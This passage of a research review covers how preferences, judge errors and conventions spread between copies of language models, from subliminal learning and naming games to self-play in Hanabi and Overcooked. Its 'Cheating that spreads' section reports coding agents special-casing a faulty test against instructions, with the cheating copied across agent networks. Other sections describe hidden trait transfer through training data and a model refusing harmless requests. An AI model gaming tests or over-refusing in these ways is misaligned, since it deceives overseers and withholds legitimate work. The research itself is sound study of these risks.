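This suggests that traits should pass much less easily between unrelated models, and in most tests they do. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model never named the cat in 1,000 answers, so some of the preference did transfer.

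*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in the transfer of a skill. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and another copy of Qwen trained on its answers. The student counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on an ordinary Qwen's answers. When Nvidia's Nemotron trained on the skilled teacher's answers, it reached only 9.5%, and its control reached 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

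Tang and colleagues distinguished several meanings of "the same model". Some of their models started pretraining with the same random weights but saw the training text in a different order, while others also started with different random weights. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and how large the increase was in those cases.

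| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same finished Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

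Every row is well above chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. But the other rows are far below the first, and the median excludes students that showed no clear effect. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to need long training, which made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

When Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the unrelated teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's base model did.

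These probabilities contain much more information than a list of numbers. A bear-loving teacher can give the word "bear" a higher probability at many points, even if the text never mentions bears. In a version of the method that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, this removal eliminated almost all of the transfer.

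Ordinary prose can also carry hints that any model could pick up. Feng and colleagues examined answers from a teacher with a preference for Catholicism, after filters had removed direct references to it. Some of the remaining answers used words such as "grace" and "reverence". So replacing a copy with an unrelated model may block patterns that only copies can pick up, but not preferences conveyed by the meaning of the text.

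### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Nief and colleagues objected that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute than training all the weights. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each table of weights. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

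Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low ranks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily from there. Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 25,800 examples, a preference for cats appeared in only 3% of answers, but with 500,000 it transferred strongly.

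Other experiments support this reply. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning from a teacher given a steering vector instead of a prompt, and Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. Blank and colleagues had also argued that transfer requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but Feng's and Tang's groups both produced transfer with plain gradient descent.

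The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is sensitive to the details of training. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose rates by how well the student predicted new number lists, as a developer might, cat and dolphin preferences still passed to the student at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences barely did.

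Nief and colleagues also found that a trait can appear mainly under the system prompt used in training, which may matter more for training loops than their other finding. They trained a student under Qwen's default system prompt on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, which is not far above the reported starting level of 8.9%. The roles in a loop usually run under different prompts, so a trait that one role picks up might stay mostly within that role, even when all the roles share the same weights.

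The trait that passes may also differ from the one the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals as a favourite and measured the change in the student's preference for all 30. They scored each change by

gain = average of log(probability after training / probability before training)

A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of them a closely related trait did. Rare answers can easily show large gains on this scale, because a rise from 1% to 3% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 40%. But the finding also held when Zhao and Zhong ranked the answers by their final probabilities. Checking a student only for the teacher's exact preference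 would miss much of the change. All their teachers and students were copies, so the study can't show whether unrelated students drift the same way.

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, according to Nature Asia. In all these experiments, researchers also gave the teacher its trait on purpose. For a trait to spread in a loop, one copy would first have to develop a trait that the others lack, and the others would then have to train on its text or probabilities. Many of the loops described earlier train the solver only on its own answers, which another copy scores, so much less information passes between copies.

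A narrow channel can still carry a preference. Feng and colleagues tested a method that selects training pairs from an existing collection of better and worse answers. It scores each pair by how much an owl-loving prompt shifts the model towards the better answer:

score = log-odds of better over worse, with the prompt − log-odds of better over worse, without it

A student trained with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs could acquire the preference for owls, although the model had written none of the answers. The scoring resembles a judge picking winners, but these runs don't test whether the judge and student need to be related, because one model did both the scoring and the learning. Tang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same method passed preferences between model families.

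### A doubt that unrelated judges share

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested what a student picks up from the judge that sets its rewards. In 814 training runs, a Qwen or Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half.

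The judges estimated the probability that each answer was right. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they accepted many wrong answers, and the students learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds. In the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was about 98%.

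The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but a strict judge based on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had known before and that had not appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had kept the knowledge.

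A rejected answer has this effect because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If seven of eight samples say "Rome" and earn 0, while the eighth says "I don't know" and earns 0.5, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "Rome" gets −0.38. The student receives the question, which is about a former state, but not the judge's reason for rejecting "Rome". A few similar rejections are enough to teach it to answer "I don't know" to questions about former states.

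Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. They used a fixed copy of another strict judge's rejections, so no judge ran during training. Llama refused to answer 31% of the unseen questions about capitals of former states when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. When they repeated the test with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

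An obvious remedy is to use judges from other developers. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each student refused after training. All the small judges and the panel used the strictest setting.

| Source of the rewards | Qwen student | Llama student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82% | 98% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 64% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 56% | 91% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 53% | 89% |
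| Majority of five small judges | 85% | 95% |
| Student's own untrained votes | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |

The Qwen and Llama students both lost the most capitals under the Qwen judge, so the larger loss seems to come from the judge itself rather than from the student and judge sharing a model family. Each student still lost more than half of the capitals with a judge from another developer.

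A majority vote didn't help because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the first four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The panel of five rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, about as many as the worst single judges. The students then refused more than their judges did. Under the strict judges, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

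The method that used no other model kept about nine in ten of the capitals. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the student before training. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the label. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of student and dataset, the average reward on new questions differed by only 0.2 points on a 100-point scale from the average after training with the answer key.

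This is evidence against the simple rule that a different judge is safer. Few signals are closer to the student than its own votes, yet those votes did far less damage than judges from four other developers. The judges' mistakes were concentrated on one kind of question, and that mattered more than where the judges came from. In Zhou's experiments, a Llama judge left a smaller gap than a Qwen judge when the solver was a Qwen. That is compatible with this result because Zhou measured wrong answers that a judge accepted, whereas the capitals were right answers that judges rejected. A judge from another family might reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

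The result doesn't show that a copy makes a safe judge, because no run used a copy of the student to judge its answers. The votes came from the student answering questions. The labels were also fixed before training, which avoids the collapse that can follow when a model keeps voting on its latest answers.

Strictness also explains part of the difference. When Yue and Vance required all 32 samples to agree, the Qwen student lost 24% of the capitals and the Llama student lost 59%. Both losses were still smaller than under any of the strict judges, although the judges' students refused somewhat more questions overall. When random rejections made the students refuse as often as the strict Qwen judge did, the Qwen student lost 18% and the Llama student lost 54%. At the more lenient setting that matched the answer key's acceptance rate, the Llama student lost only 3% and 7% under two of the four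 judges, but 38% and 42% under the other two.

Voting also depends on the student usually being right when it is confident. On one dataset, the Qwen student often gave the same wrong answer in more than 20 of its 32 samples, and training on its votes scored 3.4 points lower than training on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers.

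A different judge did work well when it was much more capable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, students lost no capitals and averaged 2.0 points more than those trained on their own votes. A panel might also do better with a looser threshold, since the five judges together separated right answers from wrong ones better than any one did alone. At a looser setting, the panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve capitals, but Yue and Vance didn't train a student that way.

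### Which mistakes spread to new questions

Mistakes about single answers spread much less. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had memorised the answers its judge accepted. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Yue and Vance also built graders with artificial errors. When a grader rejected most of the correct answers in certain visible categories, about four-fifths of the effect carried over to new questions. When it rejected answers to a random half of the questions in every category, almost none of it did. This fits the gradient experiments of Wilson and colleagues, in which errors largely cancelled unless they shared a pattern.

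Correct verdicts on single answers also generalized little to new questions. Students trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained student, which sampled 32 answers to each and refused the questions where they disagreed most. Using the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

The student models in Goel and colleagues' experiments seem to have learned more from their supervisors, perhaps because a label can supply an answer the student would never have given, whereas a reward can only favour answers the student already produces. The tasks also differed, in that a student can't work out an unfamiliar capital from learning another. Even in the labelling experiments, the students reverted to their earlier beliefs more often on new questions than on those they had trained on.

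The lost category was hard to see in the usual measurements. Students of the strict judges refused to give answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students whose grader rejected answers at random. Yue and Vance suggest checking the judge before training by having it score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. They tested only short factual answers, with training that kept the students close to their original weights. In their one test of a different task, the judges' rejections didn't fall into categories, so it is unclear how often a judge's rejections will have this effect.

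## What happens when copies talk to each other

In the experiments described so far, one copy affected another through labels, scores or training examples. Copies can also affect each other within a conversation, because each reply becomes part of the text that the next copy continues. The experiments below don't update the model's weights, so they show what habits a group of copies can develop before training reinforces them.

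### How 24 agents agree on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game, a standard way to study how shared words arise. The 24 agents are instances of one model, each with its own memory. Two agents meet at random and each picks one of ten letters. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains a list of its last five meetings and an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt doesn't mention a population, so the agents have no instruction to reach a general agreement.

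The agents still settled on a shared letter. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the three Llama models tested, one letter became dominant by about round 15, and the oldest Llama took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a letter. So did populations choosing from all 26 letters, and they always chose A, which individual agents already preferred.

More surprisingly, a population can favour a letter that its agents don't favour individually. Flint Ashery and colleagues examined this with Llama 3.1 and only two letters, Q and M. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. These habits alone can't produce agreement, because when an agent playing Q meets one playing M and both switch, the number of Qs in the population stays the same.

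The imbalance appears once agents have a longer history. The table pairs each history of two meetings with its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. An agent with no preference between the letters would produce equal numbers in each row.

| History (own letter against partner's) | Chance of M next | Chance of Q next after the mirror-image history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
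| Q against Q, then Q against M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Q against M, then M against M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| M against M, twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

With no history, agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Averaged over the eight histories in the table, they chose it 56.3% of the time, and the top row accounts for nearly four-fifths of that preference for M. Once agents favor M, an agent playing M is more likely to find a match, and a match makes it play M again. Testing a single copy with an empty memory would not have revealed this preference.

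Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked believed it was playing a single opponent. The obvious strategy against one opponent is to keep the first letter that works, but if all the agents did that, different pairs would keep different letters. Familiarity with such games may well explain why agents repeat a letter after a match, but it doesn't explain why M beats Q.

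### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to pairs of socially loaded words. To simulate very large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the models' individual preferences were nearly identical. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

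Early luck can decide which word a small group settles on, but it matters less as the group grows. In one case, the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the researchers increased the group's size. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Adding more copies to a loop would therefore be a poor way to restore variety, since large groups of the same model tend to reach the same convention every time.

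### How a minority overturns a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started populations from complete agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. A small committed group had little effect, but one above a certain size switched the whole population to its letter.

A simplified example shows why there is a threshold. Suppose an agent changes its letter when at least three of its last five partners have used the alternative. The chance of this happening to a given agent rises from about 0.9% when 10% of agents are committed to about 10% when 25% are. Each agent that changes exposes others to the new letter, so a moderate increase in the committed share can start a chain reaction.

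In the experiments, the threshold ranged from 2% of the population for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. It was lower when the established letter was the one the population tended not to favour. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned that letter without any committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people, whose threshold is about 21% to 25%. Of the seven models for which it could estimate a threshold, two tipped at 20% and five needed at least 30%. In two other models, no minority the researchers tried was large enough. The stability of a convention among copies is therefore hard to predict from human groups or from another model.

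### Mixed populations also converge

Each population in the original naming game consisted of copies of one model, and Flint Ashery and colleagues left mixed populations to future work. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested mixed populations with a similar game in *Who Is the Influencer?* A typical population had eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own label, a meaningless five-letter string, and its agents started with memories filled with that label. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory, which held the last 20 labels. The prompt offered no reward for agreement.

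The populations still converged. In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size, one Gemma and two Qwens of different generations, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, not far from an even split. In a population of only Haiku agents with empty memories, the winning label varied from run to run.

Minegishi and colleagues explain the advantage of stronger models by how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its memory. They call this assertion strength, w. An agent with w = 0 says each label as often as the label appears in its memory, while one with a high w says the most common label more often than that. If x is a label's share of what the population says, and w belongs to the model that started with the label, then

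growth rate of a label = w × x − sum over all labels of (w × x²)

For three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the population's output, the sum is 1.02, and the growth rates are +0.13, +0.05 and −0.18 over the time it takes to refill an agent's memory. The leading label's growth rate rises with its share. The largest model's label won 78% of the Gemma runs.

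The researchers estimated the strengths from the same runs they used to test the account, so the match between strengths and winners is unsurprising. The formula's predicted changes in each round correlated at 0.65 with the measured changes. Whatever the right explanation, mixing models affected which label won but did not keep several labels in use.

### Conversations with no task

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and safety, reports tests in which Anthropic connected two instances of the model with prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90% to 100% of the 200 conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the end most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (one conversation contained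 2,725 spirals) or blank messages.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move towards from different starting points, and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. But when two instances could end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

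The state appeared only in certain models. For its later card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations for each of several models. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. The newer models still became repetitive, but in different ways. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two instances couldn't finish talking.

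*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one proposed explanation, which is that each instance responds with a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the original message. Two copies have the same tendencies, so neither would be likely to counteract the drift. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Anthropic's experiments included no pairs of different models for comparison.

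### Debates between copies and between different models

Ko and Geiping compared self-play, where both agents are copies of one model, with cross-play between different models. The agents held 20-turn debates on 20 topics, with one supporting a controversial statement and the other opposing it. Ko and Geiping compared the replies' embeddings after subtracting each topic's average, so that what remained mostly reflected style and approach.

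In self-play, each model's debates ended in their own region, whatever the topic. The squared distance from a model's endpoints to the nearest other model's was 1.5 to 4.1 times the squared spread of its own. The regions also appeared when the agents had neutral roles, so the debate format didn't create them.

In cross-play, most models ended up between their own region and their partner's. Ko and Geiping define a model's pull as the fraction of that distance it travels. A pull of 0 means the model ends where it would have in self-play, and a pull of 1 means it ends level with its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665. Haiku also made its partners comment more on the conversation itself.

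Some of the measured pull may be noise. The researchers use the self-play endpoint both as the start of the movement and as one end of the line they measure it along. If that endpoint happens to be unusually far from the partner's, an ordinary result in the next debate will look like movement towards the partner. The change in Haiku's partners is better evidence of influence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

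Pairing different models also closed only part of the gap between their endpoints. Across 17 pairs, the endpoints were on average 23.6% closer in cross-play than in self-play. Two small OpenAI models ended 68.0% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart. So a different partner often moves a conversation away from where two copies would take it, but some partners have little effect. Copies also didn't always reinforce each other's opinions. In neutral self-play discussions, the models' stated views settled at different levels without steadily becoming more extreme.

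### Safer answers after a long conversation

Convergence can also improve behaviour. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models hold 60-message conversations with copies of themselves. They then gave the models new prompts that began with a finished conversation, followed by a harmful request, such as one about dangerous chemicals. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. The increase was large for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, modest for Grok 4.3 and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano.

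Four of the seven models reached a state the researchers classified as spiritual bliss, and the safety gains were larger after those conversations. But most of the blissful conversations came from the three models that improved most, so differences between the models, rather than the bliss, may explain the larger gains. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, which suggests that a long, calm exchange matters more than its spiritual content. Some of Grok's improvement was general caution, since it refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

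Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the four, although Anthropic had found no blissful endings in that generation of models. This may be because the definitions differed. Anthropic described strings of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues also counted meditative prose. They did not pair different models with each other, so it is unclear whether the safety gains require a conversation between copies.

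### Cheating that spreads

The same openness to context can spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that test's input.

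When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents who cheated after seeing an example wrote their own code, so they had picked up the idea without copying the text. Even without an example, a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

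Rejecting a cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. An honest agent's warning worked much better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the same cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with each agent connected to six neighbours, and gave each network one agent that always cheated. No submission carried a label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks without warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem reached 30% after three rounds, and warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%.

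Every agent in these networks was a copy of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid tested no mixed networks. In a smaller experiment, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. The agents may find code from their own model more persuasive, or the experimenters' cheats may have been less convincing. Testing cheats written by a different model would have helped to separate these explanations.

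Other evidence suggests that a model's susceptibility matters more than whether the agents share a base model. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A population of Opus copies might resist this cheat better than a mixed one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that a cheating habit learned in training could pass to other companies' models, while untrained agents built on the cheater's base model barely adopted it.

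### From conversation to training

Without training, these habits can fade quickly. When Vaid's networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%).

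Training on transcripts could make a habit last. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest doing this on purpose, by fine-tuning a model to behave as it does after a long conversation. It could also happen by accident if developers keep only the programs that pass their tests. On a problem like Vaid's, every correct program fails the tests, so almost all the remaining programs cheat.

How much this matters depends on how common faulty tests are. Suppose 2% of problems have a faulty test, and agents solve 60% of the others. If 30% of agents cheat on the faulty problems, cheats make up about 1% of the accepted programs. If cheating spreads to 94% of agents, the share rises to about 3%. That is still small, but every cheat would train the model in the same trick, and errors that share a pattern did not cancel out in Wilson and colleagues' gradient experiments. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats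 in a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour.

Rewarding agreement would reinforce a convention directly. In the naming game, the points appear only in the prompt, but a developer could use them as a training reward. If partners choose M 56.3% of the time, an agent earns an average of 34 points for playing M and 16 for playing Q. Training would favour M, although neither letter is better. If all the agents shared weights, each update would move the whole population towards M at once, and an agent with an empty memory would start out preferring it.

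An outside check would remove this incentive where answers can be right or wrong, because an agent would gain nothing by matching a mistaken partner. But a check on the final answer doesn't penalise habits that leave it unchanged. Two copies could solve a problem correctly and still fill their messages with emoji or a private shorthand, and training on their successful transcripts would teach the next model to do the same.

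## Evidence from games and artificial languages

Game-playing programs learned from copies of themselves long before language models could write their own practice questions. This method, called self-play, produced a master-level backgammon program in the 1990s and later superhuman programs for chess and Go. Most of the research on its weaknesses dates from before 2025. Because games take little compute to run and are easy to score, researchers could compare self-play with cross-play between separately trained agents, a comparison that is still rare for language models.

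Copies are more useful as opponents than as teammates, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. A program that plans for the best possible opponent scores higher when the real one plays badly. In their example, it gets 7 points instead of the expected 3. But a program that plans for a teammate who makes the best move scores lower when the teammate does something else. In their cooperative example, it gets 1 point instead of the expected 8.

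### Ten levers and a card game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

An agent that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine levers worth a full point, because the pair then earns that point every time. Chance decides which one. Two agents from separate runs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would have scored 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever. Nothing distinguishes the other nine levers, so the tenth is the only one that separately trained agents can reliably agree on. Self-play never chooses it because an agent and its copy can earn more by both pulling any one of the others.

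Other-play keeps the copy as a partner but shuffles its labels for the nine equal levers before each game. If J(a, b) is the average score when strategy a plays with strategy b, the two methods maximise

self-play score = J(π, π)

other-play score = average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where π is the agent's strategy and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. An agent that always pulls lever 3 now finds its copy pulling any of the nine, so it averages 0.11. The tenth lever has no equal to swap with, so it still pays 0.9, and training chooses it. Both players still have the same weights, which means that training with a copy doesn't have to produce a private convention.

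Hu and colleagues then tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they exchange hints about colours and numbers. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. Two of the methods included an extra task, predicting whether a card was safe to play or discard.

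| Training method | Score with own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods would look equally good from their self-play scores alone. In one pair of self-play agents, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card" to the other. Combining the prediction task with the shuffling worked best. On its own, the prediction task raised the cross-play score slightly more than the shuffling did, probably because it ties play to facts about the cards.

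Other-play can't remove a convention that still works after the labels are shuffled. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. Cross-play scores were nearly perfect among the simplest networks but fell as the networks became more complex and found more varied strategies. This is a reason to be cautious about applying other-play to much larger models.

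Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with agents from the same training recipe didn't guarantee playing well with people. Agents trained separately with the same recipe can evidently still share habits that outsiders lack.

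### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a population whose members learned together, and some with a model that imitated recorded human players. The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with their own kind and much worse when paired with a second model that imitated human players.

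Sixty people then played, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It led in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. The differences were smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' behavior. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they moved as if everyone would circle the kitchen in one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

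In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) found that training an agent with varied artificial partners made it better at cooperating with people. Their method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting weights and saves a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learns a cooking game by playing with these saved copies, which no longer change. In tests with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population or with a model of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

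The researchers also tested which kind of variety mattered. The table shows the average number of deliveries with two test partners, one that imitated people and one that was untrained.

| Partners during training | With the imitation of people | With the untrained partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained agents | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Agents saved at three stages of training | 10.6 | 8.6 |
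| Three stages and varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

Adding earlier versions of the same agents helped more than varying the network design. Fully trained agents may differ in which way they step aside, but all of them are competent, so an agent that trains only with them never learns to cope with a slow or clumsy partner. Earlier versions require no extra training because every training run already produces them. The table also shows that even 32 separately trained partners can be too similar in skill.

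### When a population helps

Populations that learn together tend to converge. If every member gets more reward by matching the others, they all end up playing the same way, and the population offers little more variety than a single agent. Strouse and colleagues avoided this by freezing the partners so that they stopped learning.

Even training with frozen partners would not solve the lever game, because every agent in a self-play pool pulls one of the nine full-value levers. A newcomer that pulls the tenth never matches its partner, so it has no reason to keep trying that lever. Hu and colleagues tried population training on Hanabi, but it didn't produce high cross-play scores. *Overcooked* is more forgiving because a cook can see which way the other is walking and adjust. A varied pool can teach an agent to respond to what its partner does, but that doesn't help when both must choose before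 seeing anything the other does, as in the lever game.

The pool of training partners must also contain the variety that people show. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), players can make onion or tomato soup, but onion soup takes fewer moves. All the self-play partners therefore cook onion soup, and an agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who wants tomato. More random seeds wouldn't fix this, because the reward pushes every run towards onions.

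One remedy is to search for different conventions on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this, and in one kitchen people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner. The convention found by ordinary self-play best matched people's play in about half of the situations where conventions mattered, so people were following more than one convention.

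Carroll and colleagues had suggested another approach, training one agent on many kitchens so that habits specific to one layout no longer help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens. Its agent outscored agents trained with earlier methods, both in cross-play and with models of human players. Language models usually train on many kinds of task, which may partly protect them in the same way.

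### Codes that only the partners understand

In research on emergent communication, agents have to invent their own code. A speaker sees an object and sends symbols, a listener picks an object from a set, and both earn a reward if the listener picks the right one. The philosopher David Lewis described a game of this kind in the 1960s, and research using reinforcement learning grew quickly between 2016 and 2018, according to the survey *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024).

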